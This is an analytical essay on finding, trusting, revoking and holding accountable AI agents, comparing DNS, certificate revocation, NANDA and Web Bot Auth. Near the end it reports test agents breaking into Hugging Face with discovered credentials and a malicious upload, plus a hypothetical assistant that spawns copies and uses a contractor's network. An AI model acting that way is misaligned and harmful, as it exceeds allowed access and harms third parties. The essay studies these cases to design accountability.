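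The draft's second example is stronger. John has the email address john@example.net and a personal agent on his home computer. The email provider controls example.net, so John can't publish DNS records there. The provider's control of the domain also doesn't show that John approved an agent in his name. In the draft, an identity service checks that John controls the mailbox, and the registry links his email address to an Agent Card on another company's server. His proof of control expires after a set time.

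John could buy a domain, but he would have to renew and manage it, and his contacts already know his email address. His email provider could also publish his agent's details, if it chose to offer that service. An index for people in John's position would fill a gap, but building one is a much smaller task than replacing DNS for trillions of agents.

Several organizations can run registries for this index, and each client chooses one in its settings. Without the switchboard, the draft has no way for registries to pass queries to each other. If John registers with one and a friend's agent uses another, the friend's agent gets an empty list. To find John, the friend has to know which registry he uses, or everyone has to choose the same one.

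### Finding an agent by what it does

DNS can't search for an agent by what it does, such as translating French into English. To look up a name such as agent.example.com, a resolver queries the .com servers and then example.com's, but a request for a translator doesn't identify a server to query. Mozley and colleagues leave this kind of search out of DNS-AID.

The need to search for agents by capability is the strongest remaining argument against relying on DNS alone, but it also applies to NANDA's index. In *Upgrade or Switch*, Raskar and colleagues suggested addressing agents by function, with queries such as "/translate-en-es". The small index record in *Beyond DNS* has no field for skills, and Raskar and colleagues list limited search among its drawbacks. Their July 2026 draft excludes search by capability.

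A search service can build on DNS by looking up _index._agents at every domain it knows and downloading the lists it finds. Checking 300 million domains once a day would take about 3,500 lookups a second, which is a manageable load for a large search company. To answer a request for French translation, for example, the service would then have to choose among thousands of agents that claim to offer it, some of them falsely.

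The IETF considered whether to work on this kind of search. The IETF's *Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities*, a set of slides for a July 2026 meeting, included finding an agent with specific capabilities in the main use case for a proposed working group, DAWN. According to the meeting's minutes (IETF, 2026), several engineers objected. Eric Rescorla called discovery across the whole internet implausible, and Jonathan Rosenberg called it unsolvable, though he thought it could work within one organization. Stephen Farrell doubted that DNS could handle a request such as finding an MRI scanner. Steven Mih, who builds agent systems, asked the group to remember agents without domain names.

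In the August IETF ballot on the group's charter, Roman Danyliw held up approval and asked how discovery "between organizations" differed from discovery across the internet. The approved charter, IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), dated October 22, limits the group to discovery on a local network, within an organization, or between parties that already have a trust relationship. It excludes open-ended search, ranking and indexing of the wider internet. The group will consider DNS as a basis for its protocol, but the charter doesn't commit it to DNS-AID or any other proposal.

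Other engineers are developing search as a separate layer. *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* (Bu, Courtney and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, ARD. In the August version, a publisher puts a file on its own domain that lists its agents and tools, with example questions that each can answer. Search services collect these files. An agent sends a search service a request in plain English and receives a ranked list.

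One developer tried this with 0xinsider, a service that tracks trades on a prediction market, and described the result in *I added Agentic Resource Discovery to 0xinsider so agents*. At first, his firewall blocked the search services from reading the file. On September 23, after he had fixed that, a search by topic still didn't return 0xinsider. A search by name did, but it showed entries the search service had written and none of the nine he had published.

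## Can trust be withdrawn before an agent does more harm?

A client with an outdated address for an agent usually fails to connect, but one that relies on outdated information about whether to trust the agent keeps dealing with it. Suppose the travel firm learns that its booking agent has started sending passport numbers to a stranger. The firm wants everyone to stop relying on the agent at once. Websites have long had a similar problem, because a thief can steal a site's private key months before its certificate expires.

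### How a certificate authority withdraws a certificate

A thief who has the private key for example.com and can redirect the site's visitors can impersonate the site until its certificate expires. The owner therefore asks the certificate authority (CA) to revoke the certificate. The CA can only announce that the certificate is no longer valid. The thief still has the key, so the announcement protects only people whose browsers check for it.

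The older kind of announcement is a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file with the serial numbers of revoked certificates. The browser downloads the file and looks for the serial number of the site's certificate. To check one site, it may have to download thousands of entries about others.

The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets the browser check the status of a single certificate with the CA. The CA returns a signed response of good, revoked or unknown, which the browser can typically reuse for days. With OCSP stapling, the website fetches this response and sends it with the certificate, so the browser doesn't have to contact the CA.

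Browser makers also had to decide what to do when the CA didn't answer a revocation check. If the browser refused to connect, a working site would look broken whenever the CA's server was down, so most browsers connected anyway, which engineers call soft-fail. But an attacker who can intercept a visitor's traffic on a café's wireless network can usually block the revocation check too, and soft-fail then lets him use the revoked certificate.

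### What browsers did in 2015

Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, examined how site owners, CAs and browsers handled revocation. They gathered about 5 million valid website certificates from 74 scans of the internet, downloaded the CAs' revocation lists every day for six months, and ran 244 tests on 30 combinations of browser and operating system.

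More than 8% of the unexpired certificates had been revoked. Most of these revocations followed Heartbleed, a flaw in common encryption software that could expose private keys. Before Heartbleed became public in April 2014, the share was just over 1%. Even in that emergency, only about 13% of the owners who should have revoked a certificate had done so a month later, according to an earlier study that Liu and colleagues cite.

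The revocation lists were often too big to download while someone waited for a page to load. The median certificate's list was 51 KB and the largest was 76 MB. Stapling would have helped, but only about 3% of certificates came from servers that supported it.

No mobile browser checked whether certificates had been revoked. On desktop, every browser except Internet Explorer accepted a site's certificate when it couldn't find out whether the certificate had been revoked. Chrome relied mainly on CRLSets, short lists of revocations that Google selected and sent to the browser, which covered 0.35% of all revocations. Browser makers said there was little point in checking because site owners rarely revoked certificates, and site owners said the lack of checking gave them little reason to revoke.

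### Shorter lifetimes and lists inside the browser

Those browsers are long out of date, and the industry has since changed its approach. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers jointly set the rules for public certificates, voted to shorten certificates' lives. Twenty-five CAs and all four browser makers voted in favor, five CAs abstained, and none voted against. Under the schedule in Scott Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*, the maximum lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and it will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

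The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) gives several reasons for shortening certificate lifetimes. The first is that a certificate's contents are checked when it is issued and can become untrue later. The ballot also argues that expiry is more reliable than revocation. A browser needs only a clock to enforce an expiry date, while a revocation protects a visitor only if the owner reports the problem, the CA acts and the revocation reaches the browser.

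Any Let's Encrypt customer can already choose a certificate that lasts 160 hours, just under a week (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). The default is still 90 days, so few sites have to renew that often (Let's Encrypt, *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*). The proposal that led to the current rules for such short-lived certificates let CAs choose whether to revoke them. One participant in the discussion, archived as the CA/Browser Forum's *Following up*, objected that this removed a layer of protection. If a CA doesn't revoke a certificate, a thief who steals its key on the first day can use the key until the certificate expires.

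CAs are dropping OCSP. The Forum made it optional in 2023, and Let's Encrypt turned off its service in August 2025. Mozilla's *CRLite* describes Firefox's replacement. Every 12 hours, the browser downloads an update to a compact encoding of all revoked certificates in the public certificate logs, and it checks each site's certificate against its local copy. The updates average 300 KB a day, while the CAs' full lists total about 300 MB. Chromium's *CRLSets* says that Chrome generally makes no online checks and still uses CRLSets, mainly for emergencies. Mozilla, whose browser competes with Chrome, estimates that CRLSets include about 1% of revocations.

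Firefox's system fixes the coverage problem, but revocations still take hours to reach visitors. In the most serious cases, a CA has 24 hours to revoke a certificate and then another 24 hours to publish an updated list (CA/Browser Forum, 2023). Firefox's 12 hours bring the total to 60, so a visitor could remain exposed that long after the owner reports a stolen key, even if nobody misses a deadline.

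### NANDA's promise of sub-second revocation

Raskar and colleagues argue that agents can't wait that long. *Upgrade or Switch* rejects access tokens that last for minutes and certificates that clients store for hours. *Beyond DNS* promises revocation in under a second, using verifiable credentials that last less than five minutes and status lists, in which an issuer marks the credentials it has withdrawn.

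A five-minute credential can't make withdrawal this fast on its own. Suppose an auditor decides at 10:00:00 to withdraw her approval of the booking agent, one second after a client received a credential. She can refuse to issue another, but the client can accept the one it has until 10:04:59. If the ages of clients' credentials are evenly spread, the average delay is two and a half minutes.

A status list could be faster, but only if the client fetched a fresh copy before every action. This would bring back the constant queries that CAs have just ended by abandoning OCSP. Raskar and colleagues also count offline verification among the design's advantages. An offline client can check a signature and an expiry date, but it can't tell whether the auditor has since withdrawn her approval.

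Many clients would not see the credential, because fetching AgentFacts is optional. The sample index record also has a time to live (TTL) of one hour. A client could therefore keep using a stored address, or a routing service found through the record, without learning that the auditor had withdrawn her approval. After the first handshake, the two agents don't need the index again until their session expires. Raskar and colleagues advise clients to store data for less time than the shortest-lived credential lasts. Read strictly, that advice rules out the one-hour TTL in their own sample record when credentials last five minutes.

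The paper leaves revocation protocols to future work and does not measure revocation speed. Its companion, *Upgrade or Switch*, suggests improving the web's existing system with stapled OCSP responses that last one minute, which would limit revocation delays more than NANDA's five-minute credentials. In the same paper, Raskar and colleagues also call for stapled proofs that expire in milliseconds. A message takes tens of milliseconds to cross an ocean, so many of these proofs would expire before they arrived.

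The evidence suggests that a client could stop trusting an agent within five minutes if it demands a current credential with each request. That would be far faster than revocation on the web, but it would fall short of sub-second revocation and would not help clients that rely on a stored address.

### How many actions fit into the delay?

The number of actions an agent can take on a withdrawn credential is its action rate multiplied by the time for which others still accept the credential:

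actions possible = actions per second × seconds of acceptance

At five actions a second, a five-minute delay allows 5 × 300 = 1,500 actions. The table applies the same calculation to other periods.

| Time accepted after withdrawal | Where the period comes from | Actions possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | NANDA's promise | 5 |
| 1 minute | Stapled answers in *Upgrade or Switch* | 300 |
| 5 minutes | NANDA's short-lived credentials | 1,500 |
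| 1 hour | NANDA's sample index record | 18,000 |
| 12 hours | Firefox's update interval | 216,000 |
| 6 days | A short-lived web certificate | About 2.6 million |
| 47 days | Maximum certificate lifetime from 2029 | About 20 million |

These are upper limits, and they count actions rather than harm. Five fare searches a second are a nuisance at worst, while a single message can leak a whole file of passport numbers. A slower agent also does less damage during the same delay. If the payment service allows the booking agent one payment a minute, an hour's delay permits 60 payments instead of 18,000. To keep the total to 60 at full speed, clients would have to receive notice of the withdrawal within 12 seconds. The payment service can enforce its limit even if it never receives that notice.

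The calculation starts when someone decides to withdraw trust, which may be long after the harm began. In the postmark-mcp case, the malicious release entered the public vulnerability database nine days after it was published. An agent taking five actions a second would take about 3.9 million actions in that time. Cutting the revocation delay from five minutes to one second would prevent 1,495 further actions, which is less than 0.04% of the number taken during those nine days. Fast revocation is more useful when someone notices the problem quickly, as when a bank flags a strange payment within seconds.

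### Four ways to withdraw an agent

On that Tuesday morning, the firm and its partners can do four things, each with a different effect.

Removing an agent's name from DNS or an index prevents new clients from finding the agent. Clients that stored its address can still use it until the TTL runs out, and those with an open session don't look up the name again. The agent can also contact others without a name of its own.

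*Revoking the agent's credential* affects only those who check it. The engineering company's purchasing agent might refuse the booking agent's next itinerary. But the stranger collecting passport numbers won't check. The booking agent may also log in to an airline's system with an ordinary password, and if the airline never asked for the credential, it won't notice the revocation.

If the firm does only these two things, the booking agent keeps running, with its memory, its customers' passport numbers and the company's payment card. It can still act wherever nobody checks. Unlike most websites, which do little harm once visitors stop coming, an agent can start interactions itself.

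*Cancelling delegated permissions* means taking away what other people have allowed the agent to do. The engineering company asks its bank to block the card, and the airline disables the agent's password. The bank can then refuse a payment whatever credential the agent presents. But the bank controls only the card, and the airline controls only its own bookings, so somebody needs a complete list of what the agent can use. Some services also accept a signed access token until it expires, without checking whether its issuer has cancelled it.

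*Stopping the process* ends the agent's own activity, but only someone who controls the machine, usually the firm or its hosting company, can do it. An outsider first has to find out who that is. Whoever stops the agent must also disable any program that would restart it and cancel any jobs the agent has scheduled on other machines.

Raskar and colleagues want the registry or index to enforce "kill-switch policies". An index can remove an agent's entry, but it cannot stop a program running on the travel firm's server. The index's operator could list only agents whose hosting companies agree to obey stop orders. That rule would not stop an agent that never joined the index, or one whose host ignored the order.

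### When the agent has passed its permissions on

Cancelling permissions becomes harder if the agent has shared them with other agents. Suppose the booking agent asks another company's agent to reserve a hotel and lets it spend up to $400 from the engineering company's account. The hotel agent then uses a third agent to make the payment.

If the booking agent shared its own access key, cancelling it will cut off every agent with a copy, including those halfway through legitimate reservations. If it got a separate permission for the hotel agent, the engineering company can cancel either one alone. But the company can cancel every permission that came from the booking agent only if someone recorded who gave each permission to whom. If the hotel agent has already used its permission to open an account with a hotel chain, that account may stay open after the permission ends.

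The number of permissions can grow quickly. If an agent uses three helpers, each of those uses three more, and so on for four levels, there are 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 helpers, which may belong to dozens of companies.

Short lifetimes help only if the agents can't extend them by delegating. Suppose each permission lasts five minutes, and an agent can issue a new five-minute permission at any time before its own expires. The booking agent could authorize a helper just before its time ran out, the helper could do the same, and so on. With four helpers in a row, the last permission would expire almost 25 minutes after the first began. With unlimited helpers, the chain could continue indefinitely. Requiring each permission to expire no later than the one it came from prevents this. The whole chain then ends within five minutes unless the engineering company renews the first permission.

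Raskar and colleagues say that an agent's grant of permissions to a helper must be revocable "instantly", but they don't explain how a service would trace the grant. The AgentFacts schema in *Beyond DNS* lists the permissions that an agent requires from its clients but has no field for permissions the agent has passed to others.

### What fast revocation costs

Checking an agent's status before every action would require many queries. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt's OCSP service received about 340 billion requests a month at its peak in 2025, or more than 140,000 a second. Just 28,000 agents taking five actions a second would generate the same load if each action required a check. The checks would also slow the agents down. Mozilla found that an OCSP request delayed a connection by a median of 100 milliseconds. If an agent takes five actions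 a second, one after another, adding 100 milliseconds to each would slow it to about 3.3 actions a second.

The queries also reveal who is dealing with whom. Let's Encrypt ended OCSP mainly for privacy, since the CA could see from each request which site a visitor at a given network address was opening. Aas notes that even a CA that chooses not to keep these records could store them by accident or under a legal order. An issuer of agent credentials might learn that the engineering company's purchasing agent had contacted three steel suppliers in one afternoon, which a competitor would like to know. If the client downloads a list covering many agents, the issuer can't tell which agent the client is checking. But a client that reuses the list won't learn of a new withdrawal until it downloads an updated one.

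Stapling is a better compromise. If a million agents each fetched a new signed status every minute, the issuer would receive about 16,700 requests a second, no matter how many clients the agents had. That is close to the 15,000 a second that reached Let's Encrypt's own servers after its delivery network answered the rest. The issuer would not learn who the clients were. An agent taking five actions a second could take at most 300 on its last good status. Clients would have to reject any agent that presented no current status, since an agent whose trust had been withdrawn could otherwise leave it out.

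Rejecting agents without a current status can also stop honest agents during an outage at the issuer. If the status service works 99.9% of the time, agents that depend on it lose almost nine hours a year. If a booking needs current answers from four such services that fail independently, the loss is about 35 hours. Longer credential lifetimes give the issuer time for repairs. A website that tries to renew its six-day certificate three days early can keep running through a three-day outage, but a ten-minute outage would stop an agent whose credential lasts five minutes. Liu and colleagues argue that browsers should refuse to connect when they can't get an answer, and that storing copies of the answers on many servers would make outages rarer. Those copies would have to expire quickly to avoid delaying news of a revocation. A client could also match the check to the risk, by accepting an hour-old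 status for a fare search but requiring a new one before paying.

A certificate authority (CA) that finds a mistake in its checks may still not revoke every affected certificate on time. In early 2020 Let's Encrypt found a bug in one of its checks and announced that it would revoke more than 3 million certificates, but it revoked only 1.7 million, as *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021) recounts. It held back on the rest because revoking them by the deadline would have broken too many working sites. In July 2024 DigiCert, another large CA, gave customers 24 hours to replace about 83,000 certificates after finding an error in its domain checks. One customer, a health-benefit accounts company, obtained a court order to delay the revocation, and DigiCert gave some others more time.

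The same problem would arise with an agent index, but people would have less time to decide. A competitor could send a false report about the booking agent on the busiest day of the year, or steal an issuer's account and withdraw a thousand agents' credentials. Even a justified shutdown can do harm if it leaves a traveler with a flight out and no flight home. One safeguard is to make the fastest action temporary. An issuer could suspend an agent for an hour on limited evidence, then restore it automatically unless a second person confirmed the problem. During the suspension, the agent could still finish or cancel bookings already under way with a person's approval. If the report was false, the travel firm would lose an hour's new business, whereas ignoring a true report for that hour could allow 18,000 more actions.

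## Who answers for an agent that starts the interaction?

Anyone who wants a harmful agent suspended first has to find out whose agent it is. Suppose a hotel receives forty bookings overnight from a program it has never dealt with, and none of the guests arrive. The hotel's web certificate lets visitors check whose server they have reached, but it doesn't tell the hotel who the visitors are. This used to matter less, because people who wanted to buy something logged in or typed a card number. Now the visitor is often an agent, and the hotel's server has to decide within a fraction of a second whether to deal with it.

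### Certificates for visitors

TLS, the web's encryption protocol, has a mutual mode in which the client, like the server, presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching key. Companies use this mode mainly for connections between their own systems and their partners'. A certificate's extended key usage field lists the purposes for which software should accept it, and for years many CAs listed both server and client authentication in ordinary website certificates. The travel firm could therefore use its certificate for agent.example.com to identify the booking agent when the agent contacted an airline.

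Google is ending this double use in the certificates that Chrome accepts. In *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication*, Ristić traces the change to a February 2025 Chrome policy that set a deadline of June 15, 2026. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) keeps that date for new intermediate CAs but moves the deadline for website certificates to March 15, 2027. From then on, CAs on Chrome's list must issue website certificates for server authentication only. DigiCert's *Removing the client authentication EKU from public TLS certificates* gives March 1 as its own cutoff. A certificate issued for both purposes just before Google's deadline can last 200 days, so the last ones should expire around the end of September 2027.

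This is one browser maker's rule. DigiCert (2025) reported in May that Mozilla might follow and that Microsoft had announced no plans to. But in practice all CAs comply because they want Chrome users to be able to open their customers' sites, as the podcast Root Causes points out.

Client certificates can still come from other sources. Google's policy doesn't cover private CAs, and DigiCert (2025) reported that the Chrome team had recommended X9, a separate certificate system that DigiCert sells. Agents in the Agent Name Service can keep presenting their identity certificates, which come from a private CA, but only to airlines that have installed that CA's root key. The designers of an agent index can't rely on browsers' ready-made lists of CAs to identify agents that start the interaction.

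### Signing each request

Web Bot Auth avoids client certificates by having the agent sign its web requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft for an IETF working group. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google. Websites now recognize automated visitors mostly by their network addresses or the names they give themselves. Anyone can copy a name, and cloud customers rent addresses that someone else used before.

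Under the draft, the company that runs an agent publishes a public key at a web address. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes the address in the Signature-Agent header. The hotel's server fetches the key over HTTPS, checks the signature and stores the key for next time. It can then count, limit or block requests from that web address, as it now does with network addresses.

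A visitor identifies itself by showing that it holds a key published on a particular server, so the check still depends on domain names and server certificates. Chrome's new rule doesn't affect this check, because the certificate involved authenticates a server.

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature shows the hotel that someone with a key from that address signed part of the request. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorized the booking. An operator can also abandon one address and set up another, and the protocol doesn't try to prevent this. It is meant for honest operators who want websites to recognize their agents. The person behind the forty false bookings could have signed all of them with a key on a domain he bought that morning.

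The signature may also cover as little as the name of the site the agent is contacting and the Signature-Agent entry. Anyone who sees such a request can reuse its signature on a different request to the same site until the signature expires. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours, and its sample signature lasts about three hours. HTTPS hides the request from most outsiders, but a company that relays the hotel's traffic could see it. An agent can also sign the page address and a hash of the request's body. The draft leaves the hash optional because most automated requests have no body, but a booking's body typically contains the dates and the price.

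A careless check could make the hotel blame the wrong company. Suppose the hotel's server has stored a fraudster's key from an earlier visit. The fraudster signs a new request with that key but gives the travel firm's address in the header. If the server looks up only the key, it finds a match and attributes the request to the travel firm. The firm can't detect this, because the server never contacts its address. The draft therefore requires servers to look up the address and the key together.

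A companion proposal, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a file in which operators state an agent's identity, purpose and expected request rate. The registry in the title lists the fields that such a file can contain, not the agents themselves.

### One hotel room, six checks

Suppose Priya asks the booking agent for two nights in Denver for at most $400. She approves the dates and the limit on her phone, which signs them. This kind of signed approval is a "mandate" in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025.

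The booking agent passes the job to another company's hotel agent. To do so, it gets a delegation token, a signed credential that lets one party act for another within stated limits. A 2020 IETF standard, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, provides fields for the person being represented, the agent now acting and any agents that acted earlier. A service following the standard must base its access decision on the person and the current agent. It can read the earlier agents' names but can't use them in that decision.

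The hotel agent also needs to use databases and other services at its own company, so the company's systems give the running program a workload identity token. This is a short-lived credential that identifies the program as, for example, the "hotel-agent" service. SPIFFE is a widely used standard for these tokens. Like a staff badge, the token is useful inside the company but means little to an outsider who doesn't know the company, and the hotel in Denver would probably never see it.

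The hotel agent then connects to the hotel's website, checks its certificate and sends the signed booking request. Finally, the bank approves the charge.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's signed approval | The key on her phone signed these dates and the $400 limit | Whether her employer allows the expense |
| Delegation token | The token's issuer let the hotel agent act for Priya within limits | Whether the hotel agent will follow her instructions |
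| Workload identity token | The hotel agent's company recognizes the program as its own service | Which of several identical copies is running |
| Web Bot Auth signature | Someone with the hotel agent company's published key signed the request | The dates and price, unless the signature covers the body |
| Hotel's server certificate | The server belongs to whoever controls the hotel's domain | Whether the room is free |
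| Bank's approval | The bank accepts the charge | Whether Priya wanted this room |

Suppose the hotel agent books the wrong week. All six checks can succeed, and Priya still has no room when she arrives. To find out who made the mistake, someone has to compare the dates Priya signed with the dates the hotel received. If the hotel agent signed the body of its request and the hotel kept a copy, the hotel can show that the error came from the hotel agent's company or from the booking agent's instructions to it. If the signature covered only the site's name, the hotel agent's company can say that someone altered or reused the request.

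Adding the booking agent's signature to the same request wouldn't establish consent to the booking. That has to come from something else, such as Priya's approval or the delegation token. Meunier and Major allow several signatures on one request, and one signer can include another's signature in what it signs, but they warn that this shows only that the earlier signature was there.

### Five parties behind one name

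Suppose the travel firm bought its booking agent from a software company and runs it on a cloud provider's machines. A marketing agency registered the domain for the firm years ago and never transferred it. After a bad booking, the hotel might need to contact any of five parties.

| Role | Who it is here | What that party can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The software company | Correct a flaw in the program |
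| Operator | The travel firm | Change the agent's instructions and answer complaints |
| Host | The cloud provider | Stop the machine |
| User | Priya | Explain what she asked for and withdraw her approval |
| Owner of the name | The marketing agency | Redirect or give up the domain |

A domain's registrant field covers only the last row. If the hotel writes to the marketing agency, the agency may reply that it knows nothing about a booking agent. If the travel firm took over the domain, the field would show the operator's name, but the hotel still couldn't see who hosts the agent. The firm could also change its cloud provider or software company without any change to the registrant field.

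Even this one field has been hard to keep accurate in the domain system. In 2010 NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, checked about 1,400 WHOIS records for ICANN. Only 23% passed its strictest test, which required a working postal address, a link between the registrant and that address, and a registrant who confirmed the details when contacted. Registrars earned money by selling names and had little reason to turn away a customer with a doubtful address. Since 2013, ICANN's standard contract has required them to check that a new registrant responds by email or telephone, but a fraudster can pass that check with a free email account.

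Publishing the details also exposed people who ran small websites from home. Some paid a privacy service to put its own name in the record. When registrars began redacting records under European privacy law in 2018, many hid companies' details too because they couldn't easily tell a company from a person. Someone with a complaint now usually has to ask the registrar for the details, and the registrar may refuse.

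An agent index could avoid some of these problems by giving each role its own field and having the party named there sign it. A fraudster could not then list a well-known cloud provider as host without that provider's agreement. The index could leave Priya's name out of the record, since the hotel can reach her through the operator. If the operator is a private person, whoever runs the index could keep the name confidential and promise to answer well-founded requests for it within, say, two days. But someone would have to check the operator's identity when the agent joins, because keeping a false name confidential would protect only the person who gave it.

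### Which copy did it?

Even accurate fields don't establish what counts as one agent. *How to Count AIs*, by the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, opens with a story set in 2030. A man lets the assistant on his phone improve his home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small, cheap agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his home has been using a defense contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and no company will claim the agent that approved the connection.

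Arbel and colleagues separate two identity problems. Thin identity means tying each action to a responsible person, much as banks have to know their customers. Thick identity means dividing AI systems into lasting units with consistent goals, so that the law can punish or reward the right one. They illustrate the second problem with twins, Anna and Betty. Punishing Anna for what Betty does won't deter Betty if Betty doesn't care about Anna. If each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, the law has to punish both.

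It is hard to say how many agents the story contains. The seventeen copies share a model but have different tasks. Agents built on different companies' models may work toward one goal. A long-lived agent may get new weights, new instructions and new memories until nothing of the original remains. Counting agents by similar behavior isn't reliable either, because two copies can act alike while pursuing different goals.

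The right unit for an index depends on what went wrong. If new weights make a model too agreeable, every agent that uses the model may have the fault, whoever operates it. If a hotel's web page tricks one copy of the booking agent, the other copies may be fine. If someone steals the booking agent's key, the firm has to replace the key in every copy, including those that have worked correctly.

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose an identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. They compare it to an aircraft's identifier, which lets an investigator find one particular Boeing 747 and then look up what is known about other 747s. With such an identifier, a hotel could report one session of the booking agent without blocking a thousand other customers, and the travel firm could check whether other sessions had the same fault. The agent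 could send the identifier in an extra header and sign it using Web Bot Auth. The hotel would still depend on the firm to assign identifiers honestly and keep a log of each session.

*How to Count AIs* classifies that proposal as a solution to thin identity only. Thin identity may be enough when an operator is answering a complaint about a booking. Arbel and colleagues think it won't be enough as agents work for longer with less supervision, because owners will often be unable to predict or prevent the harm their agents cause.

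### A company run by AI

The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose their names, and they would usually lose no more than their stake, as with an ordinary company. The AI manager would hold a private key and issue limited tokens to other agents. In the story, one token might let a copy of the assistant inspect the network settings, and another might let a different copy spend up to $100.

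A public registry would record each A-corp's owners, its keys and the limits on its tokens. A bank could then refuse a payment above an agent's limit, as it refuses a card payment over the credit limit. The law would treat anything signed with one of those keys as the A-corp's act, so a court could trace the signature to the owners without deciding how many agents took part.

Arbel and colleagues expect this arrangement to solve thick identity as well. Based on the economics of ordinary firms, they predict that if an AI manager gives its key to agents with other goals, those agents will waste the A-corp's money. They expect badly organized A-corps to go bankrupt and the survivors to behave like single agents with steady goals. They have built an online simulation in which language models respond to legal penalties, but the models' choices there are weak evidence about how a whole market of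 A-corps would develop.

They cite web certificates as proof that the registry's technology already works. The comparison is sound for checking signatures, but their evidence for the system's scale is weaker. Their figure of billions of checks a day counts revocation queries to Let's Encrypt's former OCSP service. It doesn't count the signature checks that browsers do, although there are surely billions of those a day too.

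The comparison is less helpful on ownership. A CA can test control of a domain automatically, for example by fetching a file from its website, but no such test can confirm which human owns a company. The ownership part of the registry would resemble a company register, and many US states don't require a limited liability company to disclose its owners. Unless officials checked the names, an A-corp's owner field could become as unreliable as the WHOIS records that NORC examined.

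A signature would also have greater consequences than on the web, where the theft of a site's key doesn't by itself commit the owner to the thief's contracts. If the law treats every signed act as the A-corp's own, a thief with its key could spend its money and sign contracts in its name. The rule gives A-corps a strong reason to guard their keys, but it would need an exception for theft. Courts would then have to investigate who used the key, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

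The largest gap concerns agents that act without presenting a credential, since an agent that breaks into a network has no reason to present one. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration won't reach deceptive agents or people who never chose to deal with an agent, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car. They would require agents to register before taking significant public actions, and businesses to check their registration. A bank can comply by refusing an unregistered agent's payment, but the victim of a break-in has no such opportunity.

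### Finding Hugging Face's attacker

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, says the attack peaked from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The next day, OpenAI contacted the site as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

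On July 19 a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity involving identities. Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that on July 20 OpenAI realized it and Hugging Face were investigating the same incident. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials during its investigation and asked the company to revoke them, and Hugging Face replied that it already had. OpenAI claimed responsibility publicly on July 21.

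The company was therefore identified nine days after the main attack began, by comparing credentials. Once investigators knew which company to ask, they could identify individual agents. About 700 had taken part. METR, one of two research groups that reviewed the attack, found that an agent called 38148c had discovered credentials and designed a malicious upload, which hundreds of other agents then used. The researchers worked from about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Instance identifiers were useful here, but only to people with access to the operator's logs.

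A public agent index would probably have helped little during the attack. OpenAI had no reason to list agents that it was testing internally, and a break-in with someone else's credentials leads investigators to the owner of those credentials. Hugging Face could have refused every automated visitor without a signature, but only if it could tell which visitors were automated.

A register of companies that run large numbers of agents might have helped more. Hugging Face could have sent each company's security contact a hash of every credential it had revoked, so they could search for matches without seeing the credentials. If the companies had to search their logs within a day, OpenAI might have found the match by July 17, three days earlier. That date is optimistic, because the two companies were already in contact that day and OpenAI's own alert came two days later. A search would have worked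 only if the credentials appeared in logs that OpenAI knew to check.

Such a register would need to list only the company that ran the 700 agents, not the agents themselves. It would miss a criminal who runs a freely downloadable model on rented machines. To find him, investigators would have to trace the attack to the machines and ask the hosting company who paid for them.

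## Who would enforce the rules of an agent index, and should they cover conduct?

If companies are expected to search their logs within a day, the register needs someone who can punish those that don't. The domain name system and web certificates each have a non-governmental enforcer.

### Why registrars obey ICANN

ICANN's power comes from the root, the list of top-level domains where resolvers start a lookup. A company that wants to run a generic domain such as .travel, known as a registry, needs ICANN to add the domain to the root, and ICANN first requires a contract. Anyone can set up a rival root, and several groups have, but most people's computers never consult one. The registry's contract requires it to use accredited registrars, which have their own contracts with ICANN. Those contracts dictate some of the terms that registrars set for registrants, such as a travel firm.

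If a registrar breaks its contract, ICANN can publish a breach notice, suspend the registrar's right to sell new names and finally end its accreditation. ICANN then moves the customers' names to another registrar.

This chain of contracts doesn't cover most country domains, including Anguilla's .ai, so ICANN couldn't send the .ai registry a breach notice about an agent on a .ai domain. Critics also accuse ICANN of using its powers too little. The Week's *How internet domain addresses are controlled* reports internet safety expert John Carr's view that ICANN is supposed to check who registrants really are but doesn't. The contracts give that job to registrars, but only ICANN can punish a registrar that skips it.

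### How Entrust lost the browsers

Browser makers don't need a contract to discipline a certificate authority (CA). They can take it off their lists.

Entrust had sold web certificates since the 1990s and was one of the best-known CAs. In March 2024 it was criticized for issuing more than 26,000 certificates that lacked a web address for its policy document. The omission put no visitor at risk, but industry rules gave Entrust five days to revoke the certificates. Entrust at first kept issuing them, and it declined to revoke those already in use because replacing them would disrupt its customers. Over the next two months, more errors and late revocations came to light. Mozilla published a list of them in May and asked Entrust for a plan.

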